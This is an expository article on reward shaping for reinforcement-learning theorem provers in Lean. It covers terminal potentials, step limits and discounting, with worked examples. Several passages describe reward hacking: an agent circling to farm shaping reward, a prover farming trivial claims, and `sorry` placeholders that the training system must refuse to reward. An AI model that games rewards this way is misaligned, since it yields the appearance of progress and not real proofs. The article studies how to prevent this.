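# Terminal potentials, timeouts and discounting in shaped theorem-prover training

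## Proof attempts as episodes, and what shaping adds

An automated theorem prover is a program that looks for mathematical proofs. Many recent provers are language models that write proofs for a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a formal proof. They learn partly by reinforcement learning. The proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempt, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to accepted proofs. On hard theorems almost every attempt fails, so the model has little to learn from. One remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards for partial progress, but the model may learn to collect these rewards and neglect the proof. In 1999 three researchers described a form of shaping that provably leaves the best way of acting unchanged. Their guarantee holds only under a condition on how each attempt ends, and proof attempts can end in many ways.

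### Goals, tactics and the kernel

The provers discussed here work in Lean, a proof assistant. A user, or a model in the user's place, states a theorem and then gives commands, called *tactics*, that break it down. Lean's reference manual defines a *proof state* as a sequence of goals, where a goal is a statement still to prove together with the available assumptions. A tactic that succeeds replaces a goal with zero or more new ones, and a tactic that cannot make progress fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

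If a and b are both true, then "a and b and a" is also true. The proof below adapts an example from the Lean tutorial chapter *Tactics* and lists the remaining goals after each tactic. The symbol ∧ means "and", and `ha` and `hb` name the assumptions that a and b hold.

```lean
theorem small (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro   -- remaining: a, and also b ∧ a
  exact ha          -- remaining: b ∧ a
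  apply And.intro   -- remaining: b, and also a
  exact hb          -- remaining: a
  exact ha          -- remaining: nothing
```

The tactic `apply And.intro` turns the goal "X and Y" into two goals, X and Y. The tactic `exact` closes a goal by supplying a term that matches it exactly. In a proof that uses `apply And.intro`, `exact`, `apply And.intro`, `exact` and `exact`, in that order, the number of open goals runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The count rises twice even though the proof succeeds, so it is an awkward measure of progress.

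The tactics assemble a *proof term*, a complete formal record of the argument, and Lean's trusted core, the *kernel*, checks that term. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not a false theorem. However, the placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, and Lean only gives a warning. This is useful for sketching a proof and filling it in later, but a training system must not reward it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the precautions in AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof rejects any tactic whose resulting term contains `sorry`. It also runs every finished proof through the standard Lean command-line tool and confirms that the proof rests only on Lean's three usual axioms.

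The *kernel reward* is the reward for passing this final check. In the worked examples, it is 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise.

### Proving as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions; here the language model is the policy. An *episode* is one run from the first state to an ending, which for a prover means one proof attempt.

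Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, treat a proof attempt in Lean as an episode. The states are proof states, the actions are tactics, and Lean computes the next state deterministically. Two states, one for a finished proof and one for an invalid tactic, are *absorbing*, meaning that an attempt can enter them but never leave. The reward is 1 on the step that finishes the proof and 0 on every other step. *Bourbaki* (2025) uses the same reward but takes the text of the proof so far as the state. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also take the text as the state, but their model writes the entire proof before Lean processes any of it. Lean then divides the proof into steps by parsing the text into tactics.

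If an attempt takes N steps with rewards r₁ to r_N, its *return* is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(N−1) r_N.

With the kernel reward and γ = 1, every accepted proof has return 1, regardless of length. A smaller γ gives longer proofs lower returns. At γ = 0.9, the five-tactic proof above has return 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The Lean tutorial also proves its version in two tactics by supplying the assumptions inside the `And.intro` steps, and a proof of that length has return 0.9. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step.

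AlphaProof instead favours short proofs by giving each tactic a reward of −1. When a proof splits into independent goals, Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch, which encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Counted this way, the five-tactic proof has a return of −3 and the two-tactic proof has a return of −2.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the prover follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the prover plays tactic a in state s and then follows that policy. Because Lean's response to a tactic is deterministic, Q(s, a) equals the reward for that step plus γ times V of the next state. V\* and Q\* are the best achievable values, and an optimal policy picks a tactic with the largest Q\* in every state. With the kernel reward and γ = 1, V(s) is the probability that the model will finish the proof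 from s.

The kernel reward is called *sparse* because that probability can be tiny. A model that picks a workable tactic half the time completes a proof needing twenty tactics about once in a million attempts. All the other attempts receive 0, including those that went wrong only at the nineteenth tactic. Search helps by keeping partial proofs and trying other continuations, but it does not change the reward. When Kim and Yun trained a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open prover, on acceptance and rejection alone, its score on the ProofNet benchmark stayed at 16.8% with 32 attempts per problem and went from 17.7% to 17.6% with 64.

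A denser reward does not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports testing a progress reward computed from the number of goals before and after each tactic, which did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure. However, the system added the progress reward only to successful proofs, so the model still learned nothing about how far failed attempts had got. The trial is therefore weak evidence about rewarding partial progress in failed attempts, where it is most needed.

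### The potential and the 1999 theorem

The obvious way to reward progress, giving a reward for each step in the right direction, can fail in a well-known way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

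Lean's `have` tactic lets a prover state an intermediate claim, which opens a new goal. If each closed goal earned a reward of 1, the prover could keep collecting rewards by stating and proving trivial claims for as long as the attempt lasted.

Potential-based shaping takes back on the outward leg whatever it pays on the inward one. The designer picks a *potential* Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising state s is. The *shaping reward* for a step from s to the next state s′ is

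F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and training adds it to the ordinary reward of that step. Let Φ be minus the number of open goals, with γ = 1. Stating a trivial claim now costs 1 and proving it earns 1, so the loop gains nothing. This Φ is a crude guide all the same: it gives −1 to the very first tactic of the small proof above, which was a good move.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that for any potential Φ, however crude, the policies that are optimal with the shaped reward are exactly those that are optimal with the original reward. This property is called *policy invariance*. Conversely, they proved that without further assumptions about the task, an added reward that does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) may make a worse policy optimal. For γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state where no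 further reward is possible. The potential must also be zero where an episode ends, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes as the only requirement on Φ when episodes are finite.

When those conditions are met, the shaped Q(s, a) equals the original Q(s, a) minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every tactic available in s, so shaping doesn't change their ranking. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal too.

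The theorem concerns which policy is best. It doesn't guarantee how fast a model will find that policy, which depends heavily on the choice of Φ. The ideal choice would be V\*, since the shaped optimal value would then be 0 everywhere and the model could judge each tactic by its immediate reward. But with the kernel reward, γ = 1 and no limit on length, V\* is 1 in every state from which a proof exists and 0 in every other state, so anyone who could compute it would already know which statements have proofs. Designers therefore have to use estimates. Some of them learn Φ while the prover trains, so the potential changes during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, although Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The examples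 here keep Φ fixed.

### How an attempt ends

A game of chess has a few agreed endings. A proof attempt on real hardware has more, and systems treat them differently.

- Lean accepts the proof. No goals remain and the kernel check passes.
- The model stops. It produces its end-of-text marker while goals are still open, or leaves a `sorry` in the text.
- A tactic produces an error. In Ousherovitch and Tewari's formal process the attempt is over at that point. AlphaProof discards the invalid tactic and continues its search. Kim and Yun, who have the whole text in hand, count the first faulty tactic and everything after it as erroneous.
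- The attempt reaches a step limit, a maximum number of tactics, turns or tokens. Searches have a similar cap, and Ousherovitch and Tewari call a search "dead" once it has used up its budget without a proof.
- A single tactic runs too long. AlphaProof has a limit in seconds for each tactic, alongside Lean's own limit in *heartbeats*. A heartbeat is one small memory allocation, and Lean counts these because the count varies less from one machine to another than the time does. In a search, such a timeout may cost only the one tactic.
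- The check of the whole proof runs too long. Kim and Yun allow Lean 15 seconds per attempt.

The kernel reward is 0 for every ending except acceptance, though the last proof state can be anything from an untouched theorem to a proof with one easy goal left. A potential assigns values to these states to reflect that difference. Acceptance is part of the task itself, whereas a limit may be an external interruption of an attempt that could have continued, so the correct accounting can differ between the two.

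### Three attempts at one sketch

A sketch with three gaps will serve as the running example. Here is one for the small theorem:

```lean
theorem sketch (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  have h1 : a := sorry
  have h2 : b := sorry
  have h3 : a := sorry
  exact ⟨h1, h2, h3⟩
```

The last line is already correct, and the prover has to replace each `sorry` with a real proof. In a serious sketch, each of the three claims would be a nontrivial lemma. The potential Φ is the share of gaps closed, so it starts at 0 and rises by 1/3 with each gap closed. The kernel reward is 1. Attempt A closes all three gaps and completes the proof. Attempt B closes two and then hits the step limit, and attempt C closes none.

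Many language-model provers learn from such attempts by *group-relative training*, or GRPO, a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It does without a value function. The model makes several attempts at the same theorem, and each attempt i receives an *advantage*

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the total reward of the attempt. In the basic method this one number applies to every token of the attempt: training makes the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, and the group contributes nothing to learning.

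With the kernel reward alone, the three attempts have rewards 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.47.

| Attempt | Share of gaps closed | Kernel reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | −0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Without shaping, attempts B and C receive the same return, so training discourages B's two correct sub-proofs exactly as much as C's fruitless ones. Shaping distinguishes the two attempts. With γ = 1, each step that closes a gap receives a shaping reward of 1/3, and each step that closes none receives 0. Attempt B's shaping rewards therefore total 2/3 when the limit cuts it off, even though it has not proved the theorem.

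## The boundary term: why an attempt must end at potential zero

Attempt B's shaping rewards summed to 2/3 because its potential rose from 0 to 2/3. If the prover had spent twenty steps on the same two gaps, with detours through trivial claims, the total at γ = 1 would still have been 2/3. In every attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the first and last in the return.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

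Take an attempt of N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The step from s_t to s_{t+1} earns the ordinary reward r_{t+1} plus the shaping reward γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), and the return multiplies both by γ^t. In an attempt of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear twice with the same weight, once added and once subtracted, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For N steps, with G as the original return, the shaped return is:

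```text
G_Φ = Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t [ r_{t+1} + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ]
    = G + Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^{t+1} Φ(s_{t+1}) − Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t Φ(s_t)
    = G + Σ_{t=1}^{N} γ^t Φ(s_t) − Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t Φ(s_t)
    = G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)
```

The second line separates the original rewards from the potentials, and the third renumbers the first sum of potentials. The potential terms from t = 1 to t = N − 1 then cancel, provided the shaping reward and the return use the same γ. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gave this derivation for attempts that end, adapting an argument others had used for tasks without an end.

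The term −Φ(s₀) is harmless. The theorem determines s₀ before the prover plays any tactic, so every attempt at that theorem has the same Φ(s₀) subtracted from its return. Φ(s₀) may differ between theorems, but the prover doesn't choose which theorem it gets. The same reasoning applies partway through an attempt. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, start the sum at an arbitrary step t and find that shaping changes the remaining return by γ^(N−t) Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t). The prover can no longer change Φ(s_t) when it picks a tactic in s_t.

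The policy can still change Φ(s_N), because its tactics decide where the attempt ends. It can therefore raise its shaped return by ending attempts in states with a high potential, whether or not those states are any good.

The problem disappears in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because, as Bahrpeyma notes, the last term then shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. Proof attempts are usually too short for the term to become negligible. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grid worlds with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, at which point discounting leaves about 4% of the last potential. After twenty tactics at the same γ, 82% remains, and at γ = 1 all of it does.

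### A reversed preference

Grześ shows the damage in a task with one decision and two endings. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to ending g₁, with reward 0, and the other leads to ending g₂, with reward 100. The designer has misjudged the endings and set Φ(g₁) = 1000 and Φ(g₂) = 10. Without shaping, g₂ is obviously better. With shaping, going to g₁ is worth 1000γ and going to g₂ is worth 100 + 10γ. The wrong ending wins when

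1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, when γ > 10/99, or about 0.101.

At γ = 0.05 the shaped returns are 50 and 100.5, so the right ending still has the higher return. At γ = 0.9 they are 900 and 109, and at γ = 1 they are 1000 and 110, so the preference is reversed. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always at the upper end of this range. A smaller γ wouldn't fix this, because for any fixed γ above 0 some choice of potentials reverses the preference.

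The potentials in this example are very bad, but under the 1999 guarantee they should only have slowed learning down.

### Zero reward or zero potential

Grześ had noticed the problem in a 2010 doctoral thesis and proposed setting the shaping reward of the last transition to zero. This works in the example above because the only transition is the last one. Grześ later pointed out that it fails in general, since the states just before the endings can have the same misleading potentials. Without a shaping reward on the last step, the sum stops one step earlier and equals γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), where s_{N−1} depends on the prover's tactics just as s_N does.

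For a numerical example, we can add a state p₁ with potential 1000 before g₁ and a state p₂ with potential 10 before g₂. Each route now takes two steps, and the reward of 100 arrives on the second step of the route to g₂.

| | Return of the route to g₁ | Return of the route to g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 100γ |
| Shaping, with zero shaping reward on the last step | 1000γ | 110γ |
| Shaping, with zero potential at the ending | 0 | 100γ |

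If the shaping reward on the last step is zero, the wrong route has the higher return for every γ above 0. If the potential at the end is zero instead, the last step on the route to g₁ earns γ·0 − 1000, which, discounted by γ, cancels the 1000γ from the first step. On the other route, the last step earns 100 − 10, removing the 10 earned on the first step. If the potential has fallen during an attempt, the last step makes up the loss in the same way.

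The rule concerns the end of an attempt and not the state as such. If a state ends one attempt and another attempt passes through it, Grześ sets its potential to zero only in the first. In code, the rule takes one extra condition:

```python
next_potential = 0.0 if attempt_is_over else phi(next_state)
shaping_reward = gamma * next_potential - phi(state)
```

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that the zero rule has a drawback when only the goal earns a reward. Every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return, so returns no longer show how near an attempt came. They therefore keep nonzero potentials at the endings and accept that the best policy may change. To recover the original best policy, they train two learners on the same experience. One uses the shaped rewards and chooses the actions,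 and the other uses only the original rewards and supplies the final policy. The second learner needs an algorithm that can learn from actions another policy chose.

### Absorbing states in the 1999 paper

The original theorem is correct, but it covers fewer kinds of endings than most programs have. In Klassen's presentation, the undiscounted version has only one absorbing state, and the shaping formula applies to steps from every other state, including the step that enters the absorbing one. One of Klassen's examples has four states with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and a goal that also has potential 9. The goal's nonzero potential does no harm because every complete attempt ends there and gains the same 9.

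Grześ objects that the 1999 paper required zero shaping rewards in the goal states but did not consider the potentials of those states. If a prover could stay in a goal state g at γ = 1, each further step would earn Φ(g) − Φ(g) = 0, however large Φ(g) was, but the reward for the step into g would already include Φ(g). The objection needs some qualification, since Klassen lists a zero potential at the absorbing state among the conditions for the exact shift of the Q-values when γ = 1. With a single absorbing state, however, that condition only fixes a constant and does not address the problem of several endings with different potentials.

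A proof attempt can end in more than one way, even in a simple formal model. Ousherovitch and Tewari define a process with two absorbing states, one for finished proofs and one for invalid tactics. At γ = 1, this process fits the 1999 setting only if the two states have the same potential or count as one state.

When γ is below 1, the theorem holds for any number of absorbing states with any potentials, as long as the process goes on forever. Suppose a learner enters g₁ in the example at γ = 0.9 and stays there. Entering gives a shaping reward of 900. Each later step gives 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100, and the discounted sum of those steps is −900. The theorem holds because these penalties cancel the 900 over an endless stay. A training program stops the attempt on arrival at g₁, so the learner never receives the penalties. Setting Φ(g₁) to zero has the same effect as applying them all on the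 step that enters g₁.

Bahrpeyma therefore treats the condition on endings as a later addition to the 1999 result. Some recent papers include this condition in the theorem. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, states policy invariance with Φ(terminal) = 0 as an assumption. It uses the theorem only to argue for the form of its reward, because its training uses group-relative scores.

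### When the last term may be nonzero

A zero potential is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Forbes and colleagues prove a more general condition: shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if, at every step t, the expected value of

γ^(N−t) Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t)

does not depend on the action chosen at that step. With Φ(s_N) = 0, only −Φ(s_t) is left, so the zero rule meets the condition.

Their own method meets the condition in a different way. It starts from an arbitrary bonus, for example one for visiting new states, gives it as usual until the last step, and then deducts everything given so far. If the bonuses for the first two steps are 0.2 and 0.5 and γ = 1, the third and last step gets −0.7. The corresponding potential depends on the whole attempt and is generally not zero at the end. But the last step deducts past and future bonuses alike, whatever the learner does, so neither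 is a reason to prefer one action to another. The proof assumes that the bonus for a step does not depend on later actions.

In a simpler case, all endings share the same potential C. Grześ analyses this case for γ = 1 by treating a policy as one unit of flow that leaves the start and divides among the endings. Shaping adds each ending's potential times the share of the flow that reaches it. The shares sum to 1, so a common potential adds C for every policy. If the potentials differ, a policy can increase the sum by sending more flow to the endings with higher potentials. At γ = 1, a common potential is equivalent to the zero rule, because subtracting C from the potential of every state changes no shaping reward and brings all the endings to zero.

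When γ is below 1, the last term is γ^N C, which depends on the length of the attempt. For example, if Φ(s₀) = 0, γ = 0.9 and every ending has potential 1, shaping adds 0.9^N to the discounted return.

| Attempt | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tactic on the first step | 0 | 0.90 |
| Accepted proof in 5 tactics | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| Accepted proof in 9 tactics | 0.43 | 0.82 |

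On a theorem whose shortest proof takes nine tactics, the best policy is now to make an error at once, although that earned nothing before shaping. At γ = 1 the three returns would be 1, 2 and 2, and the ranking would be right. A negative C instead favours long attempts, because discounting shrinks the penalty. If every attempt had the same length, γ^N C would again be constant, but proof attempts vary in length.

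### The completed proof

The zero rule looks odd when an attempt succeeds, because a finished proof seems the most promising state of all, and designers usually rank it highest. Kim and Yun sketch an idealised potential that is highest on successful attempts and collapses at the first error, though they claim no formal guarantee for their own system. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* tested a progress reward that also reaches its maximum, 1, when a tactic closes every remaining goal, although this reward is not a potential difference. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, sets Φ to 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the result, and its designers deliberately give up policy invariance so that partial progress counts.

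In the running example, the share of gaps closed is 1 when the proof is complete. Suppose attempt A closes one gap per step, with γ = 1. The table compares leaving the terminal potential at 1 with setting it to zero.

| Step of attempt A | Kernel reward | Shaping reward if Φ(proof) = 1 | Shaping reward if Φ(proof) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the first gap | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Close the second gap | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
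| Close the third gap; Lean accepts | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Total, including the kernel reward | | 2 | 1 |

Under the zero rule, the last step receives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 in total, so the attempt receives 1/3 on each of its three steps, which sums to the original return of 1. Shaping has only moved part of the kernel reward to the earlier steps that made it possible.

Zero is also the natural terminal potential because the value function V(s) counts only the rewards still to come from s. V\* is 1 when one tactic remains in a proof and drops to 0 after that tactic, because the prover has then received the kernel reward. The ideal potential Φ = V\* therefore gives the completed proof zero without a special rule. A potential of 1 there would count the success a second time, on top of the kernel reward.

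With the kernel reward, this double counting is harmless on its own. Suppose the completed proof has potential c and every other ending has potential 0. A proof accepted after N steps then has a return of γ^(N−1) + γ^N c = γ^(N−1)(1 + γc), less the usual Φ(s₀). Apart from that Φ(s₀), this is the original return multiplied by 1 + γc, so the ranking of policies stays the same as long as 1 + γc is positive. The condition that Forbes and colleagues prove is therefore sufficient but not necessary. However, a potential that is high for completed proofs is usually fairly high for nearly completed ones too, and this causes problems when failed attempts end in those states. The scaling argument also does not apply to every reward. With AlphaProof's −1 per tactic, an extra reward for finishing is not proportional to the original return.

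### A negative reward for the closing tactic

The −2/3 in the table may look like a penalty for finishing. It would be one if the prover could avoid it by doing something else. Under the zero rule it can't, because every way of continuing from a state pays the same Φ(s) back, which is why all the Q-values in s shift by −Φ(s). Here are three options for a prover with one gap left, Φ(s) = 2/3 and γ = 0.9:

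| Choice | Q without shaping | Q with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gap now | 1 | 0.33 |
| Waste one tactic, then close the gap | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Play an invalid tactic that ends the attempt | 0 | −0.67 |

Each entry in the last column is 0.67 lower than the one beside it, and closing the gap at once remains the best choice.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first released in 2003) shows what the shift means during training for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each Q-value. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, such as always taking the best action or sampling with a softmax. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending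 the equivalence to arbitrary learning rules and to neural networks, so it doesn't automatically apply to a language-model prover. The shift of the true Q-values does apply, because it holds for every policy.

The first few updates need more care, because the learner has not yet seen what the alternatives return. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) works out when Q-learning's first update for a step into an ending moves the estimate in the right direction. If the estimates start at 0 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, then the step into the goal should earn a positive total, so 1 − Φ(s) > 0, where s is the state before the ending. A step into any other ending should earn a negative total, so −Φ(s) < 0. Together these require 0 < Φ(s) < 1.

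The share of gaps closed satisfies this once the prover has closed its first gap, but the number of gaps closed does not. With two of three gaps closed, Φ would be 2, and the closing tactic would earn 1 − 2 = −1. Finishing the proof is still the best policy, but a learner whose value estimates start at 0 lowers its estimate of the right tactic the first time that tactic succeeds. It returns to the tactic only after learning that other endings earn −2.

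Negative potentials are misleading in the other direction. If Φ is minus the number of open goals, an invalid tactic that ends an attempt with five goals open earns +5 on that step. Opening the four extra goals earned −4, so the shaping rewards over the whole attempt sum to 1, which is −Φ(s₀), the same total that every attempt receives. But an untrained prover still gets a large reward on the step where it makes an error.

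Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured an effect of this kind in a grid world where the agent must find the one opening in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt with reward 0. Their potentials were minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and zero when an attempt ended at the goal or in the lava. Halfway along, with straight-line distance, a step into the lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. During the first 500,000 training steps, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with a potential based on the shortest safe path, and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Each condition had ten runs, and the comparison of deaths was exploratory. Both potentials used the same ending rule, so the rule can't by itself explain the gap between them; the straight-line potential also rewards agents for approaching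 the lava where the opening is elsewhere. Despite the extra deaths, agents learned the task fastest with the safe-path potential.

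## Failed proofs: leftover potential as unearned reward or penalty

A nonzero potential on completed proofs is harmless as long as every failed attempt ends at zero. The damage comes from the failures. At γ = 1, with a kernel reward of 0, a failed attempt has the shaped return

Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

When a proof attempt fails, the leftover potential adds a reward if the potential rose during the attempt and a penalty if it fell. Neither is part of the kernel reward. For now, every ending except acceptance counts as final, including the step limit that stops attempt B.

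### A reward for two thirds of a proof

With the share of gaps closed as the potential, the three attempts at the sketch have these returns:

| Attempt | Kernel reward | Return if every ending keeps its potential | Return if every ending has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three gaps closed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, two gaps closed | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C, no gaps closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the zero rule, the step that ends attempt B receives a reward of −2/3, which cancels the 2/3 that B would otherwise keep. The ranking in the third column still looks sensible, and some systems are designed to keep the leftover potential to produce that ranking.

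Rewarding leftover potential looks less sensible when a high potential belongs to a dead end. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues), which presents a prover for the proof assistant Coq, describes a hypothetical case in which a designer might reward the prover for simplifying its goal, because simple goals are often easier to prove. The tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with "False", which is as simple as a goal can be but is provable only if the assumptions contradict each other. Suppose Φ is 0.1 for the original goal and 0.9 for "False". A prover that applies `exfalso` and then gives up has a return of 0.8. Under the zero rule, its return would be −0.1, the same as for every other failed attempt at that theorem.

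### A penalty for opening goals

Now let Φ be minus the number of open goals. A finished proof has no open goals, so its potential is already 0. A program with this potential therefore handles successful proofs correctly without a special rule, but it can still handle failed proofs incorrectly.

An attempt starts with one goal, at Φ = −1. The prover can either give up immediately or apply a tactic that splits the goal into five subgoals and try to prove them all.

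| Attempt | Open goals at the end | Return with leftover potential | Return under the zero rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splits into five, then fails | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Splits into five, then proves them all | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The zero rule adds 1 to every return, which is −Φ(s₀), and so changes no preference. With the leftover, the failed split costs 4 more than giving up. If the split leads to a proof with probability p and otherwise fails with all five goals open, it pays only when

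2p − 4(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 2/3.

With the kernel reward alone, any p above 0 would justify the split. With shaping, a failure with m open goals returns 1 − m, so p must exceed (m − 1)/(m + 1) to justify the split. This threshold is 1/3 for two goals and about 0.82 for ten.

Proofs routinely split a goal into several. In an example from Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, proving that n + 0 = n for every natural number n requires induction, but a model trained on human proofs gives a probability of 52% to `intros`, which leaves one goal, and only 21% to `induction n`, which leaves two. With leftover potential, failing right after `intros` adds no penalty, while failing right after `induction n` adds a penalty of 1. Shaping therefore pushes the model further towards the tactic to which it already gives too much probability.

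A smaller potential makes the penalty smaller but doesn't remove it. If Φ is −0.01 times the number of open goals, the split into five is worth making only when p exceeds about 0.04. That threshold is still far too high for a theorem that the model proves once in a million attempts.

### When a partial result beats a gamble

Positive potentials discourage risk in a different way, because the prover can lose potential it has already gained. Suppose the prover has closed two of the three gaps in the sketch and then finds that the third claim is false as stated. It can stop, or scrap the sketch and start a new one with no gaps closed. The new sketch leads to a proof with probability p and otherwise leaves no potential.

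Let φ be the potential that the prover now holds, and suppose training keeps only a fraction λ of all potentials, by multiplying each shaping reward by λ. The starting potential is 0 and a completed proof has potential 1. The two expected returns are:

```text
stop now:          λφ
try a new sketch:  p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)·0
```

Stopping is therefore better when λφ > p(1 + λ), which means p < λφ/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.8, stopping is worth 0.2 and the gamble is worth 1.25p, so the prover should stop if p is below 0.16.

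| λ | Threshold for φ = 2/3 | Threshold for φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Provers do train on theorems with success rates below 0.16. For example, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* selected theorems that its model had proved in between one eighth (0.125) and one half of its attempts.

The calculation assumes that a failed gamble loses all potential. If the failure instead leaves a potential φ′, the threshold falls to λ(φ − φ′)/(1 + λ − λφ′). If the failure loses no potential, φ′ equals φ and the threshold is 0. A prover that can keep working on the third gap without affecting the other two therefore has no reason to stop early. The leftover potential only discourages moves that put finished work at risk, such as replacing a sketch or undoing an induction.

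Lean responds to each tactic deterministically, so p describes the model's unreliability, not randomness in the environment. A perfect prover would know whether the new sketch works, and on a provable theorem it would still choose the proof, because 1 + λ is more than λφ whenever φ is at most 1. The guarantee about optimal policies, read narrowly, can therefore hold even with leftover potential. But training compares imperfect policies, and leftover potential can change their ranking, whereas the zero rule preserves it.

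A failed attempt can even have a higher return than a guaranteed proof if the failed state's potential, after multiplication by λ, exceeds the completed proof's by more than the kernel reward of 1. This can't happen when Φ is the share of gaps closed, but an incomplete fix can cause it when Φ is the number of gaps closed. Suppose the program sets the potential to zero for completed proofs, as the rule requires, but not for failed attempts. With λ = 1, attempt A then has return 1 and attempt B has return 2, so the best policy is to close two gaps and leave the third open, even if it is easy to close.

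With the goal-count potential, the same mistake can make giving up return more than completing a proof. Adding 10 to the potential, so that Φ is 10 minus the number of open goals, changes no shaping reward at γ = 1 as long as every ending keeps its potential. If the program then zeroes the potential of completed proofs only, a proof returns 1 + 0 − 9 = −8, and giving up at once returns 9 − 9 = 0. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the potentials of the endings compare, not on the sign of Φ alone.

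### TacticZero's bonuses and its penalty for failure

An early prover used a cruder defence against unearned reward. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained a prover for the proof assistant HOL4 from theorem statements alone, without human proofs. The prover's state records every set of goals reached so far, and proving all the goals in any one set proves the theorem, so the prover can return to an older set when a newer one looks hard. A tactic that errors, times out or has no effect leaves the state unchanged. An attempt ends when the prover finds a proof or exceeds its budget of 50 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

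| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem with an above-average success rate so far | 5 |
| Proof of any other theorem | 15 |
| Failed attempt | −5 |
| Tactic produces new subgoals | +0.1 |
| Tactic solves a subgoal | +0.2 |
| Any other step | −0.1 |

Wu and colleagues say the −5 is meant to reduce the prover's tendency to collect reward through irrelevant progress that never leads to a proof. They seem to have added it later. *Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Theorem Proving in HOL4* (Wu, Norrish and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides from the previous September, lists the same small rewards and 5 for a proof, but no penalty for failure.

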